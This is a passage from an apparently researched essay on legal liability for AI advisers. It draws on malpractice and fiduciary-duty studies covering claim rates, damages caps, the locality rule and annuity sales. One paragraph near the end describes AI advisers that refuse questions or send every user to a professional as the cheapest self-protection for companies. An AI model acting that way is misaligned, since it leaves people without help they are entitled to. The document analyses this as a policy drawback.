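In theory, courts could make up for a low q by multiplying damages. With q at 2%, they would have to multiply by 50 and award $10 million to each successful claimant. US courts can't do this in ordinary cases. They reserve punitive damages for conduct worse than carelessness, and the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the actual loss would be constitutional.

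The formula fits strict liability best, because the adviser pays the same share of any harm no matter how careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a careful adviser owes nothing, which can strengthen the incentive to take care. Suppose another 40 injuries would happen even after the fix. If a court made a careless deployer pay for all 140, the fix would be worthwhile once q exceeded about 18%. But courts normally charge a defendant only for harm that proper care would have prevented, which puts the threshold back at 25%.

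A negligence rule is also less likely to drive useful advice off the market. A company that answers questions for free receives little of the benefit its answers bring to users. If it had to pay for every injury, it might stop answering even where its advice did far more good than harm. Under negligence, it can keep advising without owing damages as long as it takes due care and courts can recognize that it did.

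For q to be close to 1, the injured person must notice the harm, trace it to the advice and make a claim. A court or insurer must then judge the claim accurately, and whoever could have prevented the harm must pay. The success rates of these steps multiply, so if each of the five worked 80% of the time, q would be about 33%. Medicine has by far the best records of how often these steps work.

### Most injured patients never claim

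In the Harvard Medical Practice Study, Localio, Lawthers and Brennan (1991) checked a random sample of 31,429 patients hospitalized in New York State in 1984 against statewide data on malpractice claims. Reviewers of the hospital records had found 280 patients injured by negligent care, and eight of them filed a claim. After weighting the sample to represent the whole state, the study estimated that about 1.5% of such patients filed claims, with a margin of error from zero to 3.2%.

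*Negligent care and malpractice claiming behavior in Utah and Colorado* (2000) repeated the New York study with 14,700 records from 1992 and got a similar result. It found that 97% of negligently injured patients did not sue. Those who did not sue were more likely to be poor, to be over 75 and to have only a minor disability. They may have had trouble finding a lawyer, since malpractice lawyers usually take a percentage of the payment and earn little from a small claim.

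These rates understate q, the share of total harm that comes back as liability, because serious injuries lead to more claims than minor ones. But q would have to be more than ten times these rates to reach the 25% in the example. Hyman and Silver (2005), in *The Poor State of Health Care Quality in the U.S.*, consider the rarity of claims the main defect of malpractice law. They argue that hospitals often lose money when they improve care, and that lawsuits are too rare to outweigh that loss.

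Many patients also can't tell whether an error or the disease made them worse. Some may sue just to find out, according to *Health and life insurance as an alternative to malpractice tort law* (Sumner, 2010).

### How well claims track errors

The same studies cast doubt on the merit of the claims that people do bring. Of the 18 claims in the Utah and Colorado sample, 14 involved no negligence that the reviewers could detect, and 10 involved no injury from medical care. If careful and careless doctors really were equally likely to face claims, the threat of a lawsuit would give doctors no incentive to be careful.

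Better evidence comes from Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006), in *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*. They had physicians review 1,452 closed claims from five insurers, using the insurers' files as well as the medical records. The reviewers found no error in 37% of the claims and no injury in 3%. The outcome matched the reviewers' judgment of the merits in 73% of claims. In 16% there was an error but no payment, and in 10% the insurer paid although there was no error.

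Claims involving an error led to payment 73% of the time, at an average of $521,560, while claims without one led to payment 28% of the time, at an average of $313,205. Counting claims that paid nothing, the average claim cost about $383,000 if the doctor had made an error and about $88,000 if not. So a doctor who faces a claim is much better off having been careful. The earlier studies probably looked worse partly because they contained so few claims and because hospital charts omit much of what litigation reveals.

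The 2006 figures also have weaknesses. The reviewers knew how each claim had ended, which may have influenced them. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, pairs of reviewers scored 0.80 on whether there had been an error in surgery claims but only 0.42 in claims over a missed or delayed diagnosis. That is discouraging for AI advisers, whose medical mistakes will often be missed or delayed diagnoses. Sumner is also more pessimistic about trials, citing a review in which patients won 10–20% of cases with weak evidence of negligence and only half of those with strong evidence. But only 15% of the claims that Studdert and colleagues examined went to a verdict, so a system that settles most claims can be fairly accurate even if juries are not.

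Litigation is also slow and expensive. Claims took an average of five years from injury to resolution, and for every dollar that patients received, 54 cents went to lawyers, experts and courts. Defending a claim cost about $52,500. Someone who loses $300 to a fund with needlessly high fees, as in the budgeting app's case, could not realistically sue over it alone.

Black, Wagner and Zabinski (2017), in *The Association between Patient Safety Indicators and Medical Malpractice Risk*, studied hospitals instead of individual claims, measuring 17 types of adverse event (injuries from medical care) in Florida and Texas. Hospitals with more adverse events had more malpractice claims. In Florida, this held even when they compared each hospital with itself over time. They caution that the relationship may not be causal, but if it is, a hospital can reduce its payouts by improving safety. They also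 found large differences in adverse events between hospitals in the same county, which suggests that many of these injuries are avoidable at a reasonable cost.

A study summarized by AHRQ PSNet, a federal patient safety site, found no association between several measures of hospital quality and the rate of paid claims per 100 physicians. It used differences in malpractice law between states to test whether hospitals are better where the legal climate is more threatening, while Black and colleagues tested whether unsafe hospitals attract claims. Both results could be right if hospitals pay for their errors but not enough to change their behavior.

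### Fewer claims, and insurance that pays them

The threat has also shrunk. Hardiman (2026) combines several sources in *Medical liability claim frequency among U.S. physicians*, an American Medical Association report, to show that the share of physicians sued each year fell from 7.4% in 1991–2005 to 2.3% in 2016 and 1.8% in 2024. According to *Rates and Characteristics of Paid Malpractice Claims Among US Physicians by Specialty* (2017), paid claims fell from 20.1 per 1,000 physicians a year in 1992–1996 to 8.9 in 2009–2014. Although the average payment rose by 23% after inflation, these figures imply that payments per physician fell from about $5,800 a year to about $3,100.

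The evidence that safer care explains this is weak. *In From the Cold?* (Studdert and Mello, 2019) concludes that overall rates of medical injury have either not declined or declined slightly and unevenly. If injuries stayed roughly constant while payments dropped by almost half, q probably fell too.

Payments have continued to grow since then. Medical Economics' *Why physicians are getting sued less and paying more* (2026) puts the average payment at $514,000, the highest on record. Insurance premiums have risen as a result, as Fierce Healthcare's *Medical professional liability premiums rise for 7th straight year* describes. Higher premiums do not necessarily make doctors more careful. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor who reviewed the evidence for Jotwell in 2015, points out that a doctor's claims record typically has no effect on the premium. Insurers mostly price by specialty and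 place, so a careful surgeon pays about as much as a careless one in the same specialty and area.

In the model, insurance multiplies q by the share of each extra dollar of liability that the adviser pays through higher premiums. If q is 2% before insurance and the adviser pays a tenth of each extra dollar this way, q falls to 0.2%. With a flat premium, it falls to zero. But insurance doesn't cover the time, sleep and reputation that doctors lose when a patient sues. Engstrom adds that doctors also have moral and professional reasons to be careful, and that some evidence suggests they respond more to the legal threat they perceive than to the actual threat. Insurance reduces the threat less for large hospitals, because many of them insure themselves and so pay their own claims.

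An adviser can also reduce its expected liability by lowering q instead of p. In medicine, the usual worry is that doctors will do this by hiding their mistakes. *To Err Is Human*, an influential 1999 report by the Institute of Medicine, argued that the threat of malpractice suits discourages doctors from disclosing errors. Hyman and Silver reviewed the evidence and found no rigorous support for this, in part because doctors have other reasons to hide mistakes, including a professional culture that shames people who make them.

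AI companies can limit their liability more directly through their terms of use. If the 100 injured users in the example were on a free plan and courts enforced OpenAI's $100 cap, they would collect at most $10,000 in total for $20 million of harm. At that q of 0.05%, the threat of lawsuits would not justify a $5 million fix, or even a $50,000 one. Deterrence therefore depends at least as much on whether courts enforce such terms as on the standard of care they apply.

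### Lo's objection

Andrew Lo, a finance professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubts that AI can be a trustworthy adviser while nobody can punish it. In PYMNTS's *MIT Expert Finds Limits in AI's Ability to Offer Financial Advice*, he says that AI clearly has the financial expertise but cannot suffer consequences for a mistake to the same degree as a human adviser. A human who betrays a client risks regulatory penalties, a lawsuit and sometimes a criminal charge. Without that risk, Lo says, the principle of putting the client's interests first "has no teeth". In Vereckey's *Want to use AI to plan your retirement?*, he says that a language model that trades ahead of its users "will not go to prison".

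The law would act on a company, which is also the reply to the objection that software cannot be loyal. The company decides how much to spend on precautions, and it can pay damages. Knowledge at Wharton notes that registered robo-advisers already work this way. In *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, Marks would extend the approach so that the deployer owed fiduciary duties within the scope of what its system undertook to do, and could not disclaim them in boilerplate terms.

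Lo is right about most AI advice today, because it is unclear whether any company owes such a duty. Sebastian Benthall, who has worked on designing fiduciary systems, told CNBC that the question of who is responsible is "really unresolved". But a court or legislature could close this gap in the law without changing the software.

Part of Lo's objection still holds. A lawyer can lose her license over one client, but a corporation cannot go to prison, and the engineers who tune a model seldom face personal liability for its answers. A company also can't pay more than it has. If the budgeting app has assets of $2 million and no insurance, it will not spend $5 million on a fix to avoid liability, even if q is 1, because bankruptcy would cost it at most $2 million.

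The company that is sued may also be unable to fix the fault. The hospital with the symptom checker, for example, may have to pay for a fault in the model's training. It can switch to another model or, if it has the bargaining power, demand that the developer cover its losses. Otherwise the threat of a lawsuit doesn't reach the developer, which could correct the training. Where the fault lies in the model, making the developer liable would deal with both problems, since developers can fix their models and are often richer than the businesses that build on them.

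Lo himself plans to build a better adviser. *AI and Financial Agents with MIT CSAIL Professor Andrew W. Lo* (Woods, 2026) describes a model that Lo intends to train on all US laws, regulations and court cases involving financial ethics, so that it learns how people have cheated clients in the past. He plans to release it free to the public. *Lo & Ross on Large Language Models and Fiduciary Duty* (Legal Theory Blog, 2026) gives the abstract of a related paper, which proposes building fiduciary standards into AI systems through compliance modules and rules that regulators help to design. Work like this could make loyal advice cheaper to provide, but it would not by itself give a brokerage a reason to use the loyal model if another one led to more fund sales.

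### One fault and many users

An AI adviser may give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks a similar question, and one change can correct it for all of them, whereas a doctor who misreads a symptom harms one patient at a time, and correcting the habit helps only that doctor's later patients. The AI fix costs about the same however many people it protects, so deterrence can work at a much lower q. If the $5 million fix in the example prevented 1,000 injuries instead of 100, it would save the deployer money once q exceeded 2.5%. At a q of 2%, it would have to prevent more than 1,250 injuries.

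This favors action on common faults in widely used systems. A rare fault, or one in a product with few users, may stay below the threshold. The example also assumes the repair has no side effects, but retraining a model to answer one question better can make other answers worse, and a developer may have to run expensive tests to check for that.

Doctors have had to work hard to learn from one another's errors. Hyman and Silver cite the history of anesthesia as evidence that care improves as the risk of being sued rises. Researchers studying that specialty's failures had to gather 1,004 claims from 17 insurers. An AI company with millions of conversations on its own servers could look for a pattern in an afternoon.

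Those records may also help users prove their claims. In *Togstad*, the lawyer and the client gave different accounts of what he had told her. A chat log would show what the adviser said, and often what the user had told it beforehand. For *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, Baldinger (2026) obtained records from an investment platform that linked users' questions and the AI's answers to their later trades. Users who adopted the assistant moved money from individual stocks into index funds, by 7.6 percentage points on average, and became better diversified. That shift was beneficial, but an expert witness could use the same kind of records to trace losses if an assistant had steered its users into bad investments.

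Most chatbots record only the conversation, which can't show whether the user followed the advice, what happened next or what she would have done without it. Causation would remain as hard to prove as in other malpractice cases, and sometimes harder, because a person who asks a chatbot about chest pain may also search the web and ask a friend. The company also normally controls the records. If they serve mainly as evidence against the company, it has a reason to delete them as soon as it can, just as the fear of being sued supposedly makes doctors keep quiet about errors.

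Claims too small to bring alone could be worth bringing if users who received the same wrong answer could sue together. A thousand people who each lose $300 have lost $300,000, which is enough to interest a lawyer, and the same wrong answer in all their logs would be strong evidence of a common fault. But the arbitration clause in OpenAI's terms would make each of them bring a separate claim in arbitration, unless they had opted out in time.

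None of this helps a user who doesn't know the advice was wrong. Lo observes that a chatbot delivers good and bad financial advice in the same confident tone, so nothing in the answer prompts suspicion. If a chatbot wrongly tells someone she has no legal claim, she may let the deadline pass and never think about it again. A patient who was told that a cancer was a harmless lump will eventually learn of the cancer, but may not connect the late diagnosis with a chatbot conversation a year earlier. Even among hospital patients, who at least know that someone treated them, only 2% or 3% of those injured by negligence made a claim.

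The company is in a better position to notice, because it could search its logs for an answer it now knows to be dangerous and identify everyone who received it. Lange's duty to investigate would raise q only if the company also had to tell those users what it found.

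## What changes in malpractice law did to the quality of medical care

If the threat of a lawsuit makes doctors more careful, care should get worse when the law weakens that threat. US states have changed their malpractice laws often enough for researchers to test this. Malpractice insurance became scarce or expensive in the mid-1970s, the 1980s and the early 2000s, and each time medical societies and insurers pressed legislatures to make suits harder to bring or less rewarding to win. According to Courtemanche and Garuccio, every state now has at least one such reform.

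### Comparing states before and after a reform

Simply comparing states that have a reform with states that lack it would be misleading, because the two groups also differ in wealth, health and hospitals. Most of the better studies compare changes instead. Suppose that injuries in a state that reforms its law rise from 50 to 56 per 1,000 hospital patients, while in states that keep their old law they rise from 40 to 43. The estimated effect of the reform is

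(56 − 50) − (43 − 40) = 3 injuries per 1,000 patients

The method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that without the reform, injuries would have risen equally in both places. Researchers can't prove this, but they can check whether injury trends in the two places already differed before the law changed. States also acted in different years, so a new drug or a national recession is unlikely to have coincided with all the reforms.

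Researchers usually study this question through damages caps, which legally limit what an injured person can recover. Most caps apply to noneconomic damages, meaning compensation for pain and suffering, which make up more than half of a typical malpractice award. The limits vary widely. In 2014, California's was $250,000 and Wisconsin's was $750,000. Caps are useful for this research because they took effect on clear dates and because legislatures usually passed them in response to insurance prices, not changes in the safety of care. In the deterrence model, a cap lowers q, the share of the harm that the adviser bears, but does not change the standard of care.

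It is less certain that caps lower q by much. Insurance already pays most awards, so a cap affects a doctor mainly by making lawyers less willing to take cases. *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Healthcare Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2015) cites an estimate by Myungho Paik and colleagues that claims fell about 29% after states adopted caps. Donohue and Ho, in *The Impact of Damage Caps on Malpractice Claims*, studied caps adopted between 1991 and 2004 and found no evidence that they changed the number of claims. They also found that standard difference-in-differences estimates were highly sensitive to the choice of statistical model. Among studies with reasonably strong designs, Courtemanche and Garuccio counted ten findings that caps or general reforms reduced malpractice risk (measured by claims, premiums or doctors' own perceptions), three null results and no increases. Caps probably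 weaken the threat of liability, but perhaps not enough for a change in care to show up in hospital statistics.

### What the reviews found

*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies published between 1990 and 2019. The studies measured the threat of liability in several ways, including damages caps, insurance premiums and the frequency of paid claims. Most found no association between the threat of liability and the quality of care.

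| Outcome | Studies | No association | Some evidence of an association |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childbirth, such as birth injuries | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as patient safety and satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

The rows add up to more than 37 because some studies measured several outcomes. Mello and colleagues describe the positive findings as limited, or as significant only in some analyses. The study designs varied too much for them to combine the results into one average effect, and they conclude that greater liability, at least in its current form, was not associated with better care.

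Courtemanche and Garuccio's broader review, from January 2026, covers more than 100 pieces of evidence on how reforms affected the quality, amount and cost of care and the supply of doctors. Much of that research is about defensive medicine, which means giving tests or treatments, or avoiding patients, to reduce the risk of being sued rather than to help the patient. Doctors admit to it. *Burnout, PTSD, and Medical Error* describes a survey of 282 physicians who had recently faced a claim, in which 36% said they now ordered more tests, 22% said they avoided certain patients and 20% said they avoided certain procedures.

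Researchers look for reforms that reduced the amount of care and check whether patients did worse, because a survey can't establish whether the extra tests were useless. If patients did no worse, the care that was cut was probably defensive. Courtemanche and Garuccio find this pattern for caps on noneconomic damages, at least outside childbirth and diagnostic testing. Caps led to fewer heart bypasses, angioplasties, stents and antibiotic prescriptions, mostly with no measurable increase in deaths or avoidable admissions. Caps also increased the number of doctors in some states, particularly in the specialties with the highest risk of a lawsuit.

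The pattern is weaker where one would most expect it. Studies disagree about whether caps reduce unnecessary testing, probably the best-known kind of defensive medicine, and one found that imaging of Medicare patients increased. For childbirth, the review reports ten findings that reforms reduced intensive procedures such as cesarean sections, ten that reforms increased them, and 30 null results.

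The findings on quality were not all reassuring either. One of the stronger studies found more deaths from medical and surgical complications after damage caps, and another found more nonfatal injuries. "No clear harm" is a fair description of this mixed record, but it doesn't mean that researchers have shown caps are safe. Courtemanche and Garuccio add that abolishing malpractice liability would look like a success by most measures in this literature. It would end defensive medicine and probably attract more doctors, but injured patients would get no compensation.

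### Five states that capped damages

*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) provides the best evidence that liability protects patients. It compares hospital injuries in five states that capped noneconomic damages between 2003 and 2005 (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas) with injuries in states that adopted no cap in the same period. Zabinski and Black measured injuries with the federal Patient Safety Indicators, which use the codes on hospital bills to identify likely preventable injuries, such as some infections and surgical accidents.

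According to Engstrom's review for Jotwell, an earlier version of the study with 26 comparison states found that preventable injuries rose by 10% to 15% after the caps. The increase was similar across most kinds of injury and across the five states. It was gradual, so a study that followed patients for only a year or two after a reform could have missed most of it. The published article reports increases in certain nonfatal injuries but not in deaths. Zabinski and Black think hospitals and doctors made more mistakes, though usually not fatal ones.

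Relias Media, in an article for hospital risk managers, attributes the decline to clinicians relaxing once they know the consequences are limited. That fits the deterrence model, but Engstrom finds the result surprising, since doctors had little to lose even before the caps. The caps may have mattered more to hospitals, which often pay their own claims and decide how much to spend on preventing infections and falls. Cuts to that spending would also explain a slow decline better than a sudden change in doctors' attitudes would.

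The billing codes miss many injuries, as Zabinski and Black acknowledge, and something else may have changed in the five states at about the same time. Still, unlike many of the studies with null results, this study measures the kind of harm that malpractice law is supposed to prevent.

### Raising the standard instead of the penalty

Frakes and Jena studied a different kind of reform. Under the locality rule, courts had traditionally compared a doctor with other doctors in the same area. If most obstetricians in a region handled difficult deliveries badly, one who did the same was not negligent. Between 1977 and 2005, the years they studied, about 16 states switched to a national standard. The switch raised the legal standard in states where care was worse than average and arguably lowered it where care was better.

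Their four main measures were deaths in the hospital from conditions such as heart attack and stroke, hospitalizations that good outpatient care should have prevented, serious tears during childbirth, and preventable complications of delivery. In states that started with poor results, the new standard was followed by these changes:

- hospital deaths from the selected conditions fell by 7%
- avoidable hospitalizations fell by 42%
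- serious tears in childbirth fell by 33%
- preventable complications of delivery fell by 33%

Some percentages in the draft are larger, such as 54.5% for avoidable hospitalizations, because they are coefficients on logarithms stated directly as percentages, which is a close approximation only for small changes. Nationally, about 16 in 100 deliveries had a preventable complication, so a reduction of a third would prevent complications for about five mothers in every 100.

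In states that started with good results, Frakes and Jena found no clear decline after the switch. Doctors apparently improved when the legal standard rose but did not get worse when it fell.

States with unusually bad results tend to improve anyway, so Frakes and Jena checked the years before each reform and found no sign that the weak states were already catching up. But the estimates for deaths and tears were no longer statistically significant once they allowed each state its own long-term trend, and weighting the data differently reduced the effect on avoidable hospitalizations to between 23% and 30%. Each figure also rests on only some of the 16 states. The direction of the effect is more credible than its size, because it is hard to believe that a change in how courts judge doctors could by itself prevent two in five avoidable hospitalizations, few of which ever lead to a lawsuit.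 The published version, Frakes and Jena (2016), is more cautious than the drafts and concludes only that quality "may improve" when the law sets a higher standard.

Damages caps had almost no effect in the same data. With all controls included, the largest increases compatible with the data were 2.1% for deaths, 1.2% for avoidable hospitalizations, 4.5% for tears and 5.7% for delivery complications.

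A model in Frakes and Jena's 2014 draft explains why the two reforms might work so differently. Suppose a precaution costs the doctor $400 and its benefit to the patient is $1,000 × s, where s is the severity of the illness on a scale from 0 to 1. Doctors should take the precaution whenever s is above 0.4. But if they estimate the benefit at only $500 × s, they will take it only when s is above 0.8, and that becomes the custom.

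A patient with a severity of 0.6 should get the precaution but doesn't. If courts judge doctors by custom, the doctor is not negligent and owes nothing, so doubling or capping damages would not change this patient's care. If the law instead requires the precaution at severities of 0.4 and above, the doctor has a reason to provide it. By the doctor's calculation, the precaution costs $400 and does $300 of good, so omitting it saves $100, but the $600 in damages the doctor would then face is enough to change the decision.

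In the model, damages can have some effect even under a customary standard, because courts sometimes misjudge what the custom is and a nervous doctor may do a little more than colleagues to be safe. But that doctor has to guess what a court might want.

The example assumes that the doctor would have to pay the full $600. If doctors were held liable for only 2% of the harm, the expected payment would be $12, far less than the $100 saved. So fear of damages probably doesn't fully explain Frakes and Jena's results, even with the stress and harm to reputation that a lawsuit brings. They suggest that doctors also learn from a new standard. Doctors who find out that colleagues elsewhere do something differently may decide that those colleagues are right, and would then have no reason to go back if the law later became more lenient. This would explain why care did not decline in the states that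 started with good results.

### Who pays for a shared mistake

In *First Do No Harm?* (2008), Janet Currie and W. Bentley MacLeod compared two reforms using US birth records from 1989 to 2001. Cesarean sections and preventable complications of labor both became more common after caps on noneconomic damages and less common after reforms of joint and several liability.

Joint and several liability lets an injured person collect the full amount from any one of the defendants. For example, a jury might award $5 million for a birth injury and find the doctor 80% at fault and the hospital 20%. If the doctor has only $1 million of insurance, the family can collect the other $4 million from the hospital. Under a typical reform, the hospital would owe only its own 20%, or $1 million. The family would have to collect the remaining $4 million from the doctor, which gives its lawyer more reason to pursue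 the doctor and the doctor more reason to avoid the injury. One such reform, in West Virginia in 2005, stopped people from collecting full damages from a defendant who was 30% or less at fault.

Both reforms are supposed to reduce liability, and insurers and medical societies have lobbied for both. But a cap lowers the cost of a mistake to the doctor who made it, while the other reform moves more of the cost onto whoever made the mistake. They had opposite effects, as the deterrence model predicts. The results for cesareans don't fit well with the usual account of defensive medicine, in which fear of lawsuits makes doctors operate too much. An unnecessary cesarean can injure the mother, and doctors usually earn more from one than from a normal delivery, so fear of a lawsuit may sometimes discourage them from operating.

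Later research supports the finding on joint and several liability better than the one on caps. In Courtemanche and Garuccio's review, six results show better childbirth outcomes after reforms of joint and several liability, three show no effect and none shows harm. For caps, most studies find little effect on infant deaths or complications, and five of the stronger studies find no effect on cesareans in either their main sample or an important part of it. Frakes and Jena also object that Currie and MacLeod's data begin too late, since most states adopted their caps in the 1980s. By their list, only Illinois, Montana and North Dakota adopted a cap between 1989 and 2001, though several other states lost theirs. An estimate based on so few changes could easily reflect something else that happened in those states.

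### Patients who could not sue

A cap only partly reduces the threat of a lawsuit, but Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber found a group of patients for whom that threat was absent. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) describes their study of the US Military Health System, which insures service members, retirees and their families. Active-duty patients treated by military doctors on a base could not sue for malpractice. Their families could, and so could active-duty patients treated at a civilian hospital.

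Frakes and Gruber had records on nearly 12 million people from 2003 to 2013. They compared the hospital care that active-duty patients received on base, where they could not sue, with the care they received off base, where they could. They then subtracted the same difference for patients who could sue in both places, such as family members. If care on base cost 12% less than care off base for active-duty patients, say, and 7% less for family members, the effect of immunity would be a reduction of five percentage points. They also studied what happened when hospitals on some bases closed and active-duty patients went to civilian doctors, whom they could sue.

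Both methods produced about the same results. Patients who could not sue received about 5% less hospital care, measured by its cost, and 22% less diagnostic testing. Frakes and Gruber found no evidence that these patients were more likely to die or to return to the hospital. The published article, *Defensive Medicine* (2019), calls the evidence on spending "suggestive".

The study is the clearest evidence that liability causes some wasteful testing, but it is weaker evidence that liability does nothing for safety. Active-duty patients tend to be young and fit, so few of them die in the hospital even if their care is mediocre. Counting deaths and readmissions would also miss most of the nonfatal injuries that Zabinski and Black counted. Military doctors are more likely than other doctors to be on salary, so they have less to gain from ordering a test. The immunity also protected them only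 from lawsuits, and they could still lose their licenses or be disciplined by superior officers.

Courtemanche and Garuccio describe a companion study of childbirth in the same military health system, in which immunity led to more cesareans but had no detectable effect on the health of mothers or babies. Many military doctors are on salary, so higher fees for cesareans can't fully explain the increase. Currie and MacLeod also found more cesareans when liability was weaker.

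### Why the studies disagree

Many of the null results may be imprecise. A study that finds no significant effect may have ruled out any large one, or it may have had too little data to tell, and a count of 15 null results out of 20 doesn't distinguish between these cases. Courtemanche and Garuccio warn that the second case is common in research on state laws, where there are at most 50 states to compare and far fewer that change their law at a useful time.

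Frakes and Jena's results for caps are among the more precise, but they still leave much uncertain. In the 2014 draft, they also estimated the effect of a reform that eliminated the whole award. Their central estimates were close to zero or slightly favorable to patients, but the upper limits were a 17% rise in deaths from the selected conditions and a one-third rise in serious tears in childbirth. The data therefore largely rule out serious harm from an ordinary cap, but not from abolishing damages altogether.

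Zabinski and Black's finding of a 10% to 15% increase looks incompatible with the small effects of caps in Frakes and Jena's data. The results may differ partly because Frakes and Jena left out surgical injuries, reasoning that a reform might change who has surgery. Their data also end in 2005, only a year or so after the caps in Florida and Texas took effect, which may have been too early to show the gradual increase that Zabinski and Black found.

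Older statistical methods also handle slow effects poorly. Suppose a cap raises injuries by a further two per 1,000 patients each year after a state adopts it, and State A adopts one in 2000 and State B in 2005. An ordinary analysis of both states will partly use A as the comparison for B. From 2005 on, injuries rise by the same amount each year in both states, so B's cap appears to have no effect. Econometricians worked out how serious this problem could be only in the last decade or so, and Courtemanche and Garuccio note that few studies of malpractice reform correct for it. Zabinski and Black's study is less vulnerable because its five states adopted caps within three years of each other and the comparison states adopted none in that period.

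Deaths are also a poor measure of negligence. Most people who die of a heart attack would have died under a careful doctor too, and many careless mistakes cause pain, a longer hospital stay or a second operation instead of death. If a reform increased negligent injuries by a tenth, the overall death rate might hardly move. Income, diet and access to a doctor affect general mortality at least as much as treatment does, and Frakes and Jena chose their measures for this reason.

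Some studies may have confused cause and effect. In *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care*, an editorial published alongside Mello and colleagues' review, Sage and Underhill point out that 21 of the 37 studies measured the threat of liability by the number or cost of claims, or by the cost of insurance. Doctors who injure more patients attract more claims, so places with many lawsuits could have worse care even if lawsuits made doctors more careful. Studies of legal reforms mostly avoid this problem.

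Another explanation is that many doctors do not know the law. Sage and Underhill write that physicians learn about malpractice more from rumors, premiums and political campaigns than from evidence, and that their understanding changes little with real differences in risk. In Courtemanche and Garuccio's review, one study found that reforms reduced the pressure doctors felt, and another found little or no relationship. A doctor who hasn't heard of a new cap can't become careless because of it. Sage and Underhill add that the threat of lawsuits improves care only if doctors believe that good care prevents them. Doctors who think lawsuits are random will protect themselves with extra tests instead.

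Finally, if caps make some doctors less careful but also bring more doctors to places that need them, the two effects could cancel out in a state's average, even though careless doctors would still injure some patients.

Together, the studies suggest that changing the amount of damages within the range states have tried is unlikely to have a large effect on deaths, but could plausibly affect less serious injuries. The evidence for defensive medicine is somewhat better, mainly because of the military study, though it is far from uniform.

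### From doctors to AI advisers

Almost all of this research looks at changes in liability for people who already have medical training, a license and a professional conscience. Even the military doctors, who had no liability at all, were trained and licensed. If those are the main reasons doctors provide good care, changing damages will seem to have little effect. A company that offers an AI adviser starts with no license and, as long as its terms hold up in court, little liability. It could lose its reputation and customers, but we can't tell from these studies how well those risks would substitute for the other safeguards.

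Raising liability for AI from almost nothing might therefore matter more than raising it further for doctors. A large company may also respond more strongly than a busy physician because it has lawyers who read new statutes, so it is less likely to overlook a change in the law. Sage and Underhill expect liability to work better on organizations than on individual doctors, because most medical errors have organizational causes and a hospital can change its procedures. An AI developer has even more control over its system than a hospital has over its staff. However, none of these studies tested such a company, and Zabinski and Black could not separate the hospitals' decisions from the doctors', so their results are only indirect support.

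Frakes and Jena's results bear most directly on the choice of a standard of care for AI. A court that compared a chatbot only with other chatbots would be applying something like the locality rule. If every chatbot on the market recommended painkillers without asking about kidney disease, no company would count as negligent, and higher damages would give none of them a reason to add the question. A rule that required the question would put pressure on all of them. This suggests that what the law requires may matter more than how much it makes companies pay, but the evidence comes from one legal change, in about 16 states, that applied to human doctors.

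If the national standard worked mainly by informing doctors, it is less clear what a legal standard would add for AI. A developer can look up what good doctors do without waiting for a court to tell it, and may already have trained its model on the same guidelines. A legal standard would still help where the company knows what good advice requires but such advice is expensive to provide or unpopular with users. A list of specific duties would also be easier to turn into tests than an instruction to be as careful as everyone else.

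Research on defensive medicine suggests that liability has a drawback. A doctor who fears a lawsuit can order another scan, and usually somebody pays for it. A company with an AI adviser can protect itself most cheaply by refusing the question or telling every user to see a professional. Seeing one can be expensive for someone without insurance, and the advice is useless to someone who can't get an appointment. The harm to these users would also be hard to detect. Frakes and Gruber could look for patients who returned to the hospital, but nobody keeps records of people who closed the app and did nothing.

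Currie and MacLeod's results bear on how developers and deployers should share liability. If a court found both the hospital with the symptom checker and the model's developer at fault, joint and several liability would let the patient collect everything from the hospital, even if the developer was mostly at fault. Dividing liability by fault would give the developer a stronger incentive to fix the model. But if a small developer with no money were mostly at fault, the patient would bear most of the loss.

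## What a fiduciary duty changed in financial advice, human and automated

Malpractice research mostly measures how carefully doctors work. Finance offers a better test of the duty of loyalty, because some sellers of an investment owe the buyer a fiduciary duty while others selling the same investment do not.

Much of the research concerns annuities, contracts with an insurance company that usually provide an income in retirement. The buyer of a deferred annuity pays now and draws the income years later. In a variable annuity, the money goes into investment funds, so the annuity's value rises and falls with the market. Few buyers can compare the fees, and brokers have a reason not to help them. Insurers typically pay brokers higher commissions for selling more expensive annuities, according to *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2022).

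### Brokers under different state laws

A registered investment adviser is a fiduciary in every state. A broker is a fiduciary only in some states, where courts impose the duty under common law, the law that judges develop case by case. Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2025), in *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice*, used this variation to study individual sales of deferred annuities. They compared sales near borders between states with different broker duties, because customers on the two sides are likely to be similar.

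The duty raised risk-adjusted returns by a quarter of a percentage point. Adjusting for risk matters because a broker can raise expected returns just by selling riskier products. Someone who invests $100,000 for 20 years would end up with about $13,000 more at 5.25% a year than at 5%.

The duty also reduced the entry of affected firms by 16%, which might explain some of the improvement. A fiduciary duty can raise a firm's fixed costs, such as compliance staff, which it pays however good its advice is. It can also make bad advice more expensive, because clients can sue over it more easily. If only fixed costs rose, firms would have no new reason to recommend better annuities, and the average quality of annuities sold could improve only if the firms that stayed out would have sold worse ones.

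A rough calculation suggests that this can't be the whole explanation. Suppose that all firms are the same size, 16% of them disappear, and the rest go on selling what they sold before. For the average return to rise by 0.25 percentage points, the missing firms' annuities must have returned about 1.3 points less than the original average:

0.16 × 1.31 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 0.25

That would be a very large gap between firms in the same business. Bhattacharya and colleagues separate the two effects with a model of how firms decide whether to enter the market and what to recommend, and conclude that both matter. In their simulations, advice keeps improving as the duty gets stricter. That result is less certain than the 25 basis points because it depends on the model being right about rules stricter than those they observed.

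### The Labor Department's 2016 rule

Egan and colleagues studied variable annuities before and after the US Department of Labor issued a 2016 rule intended to hold brokers nationwide to a fiduciary standard when they advised on retirement savings. They estimated that sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors' interests. Insurers could therefore sell more annuities by raising brokers' pay than by offering customers a better deal.

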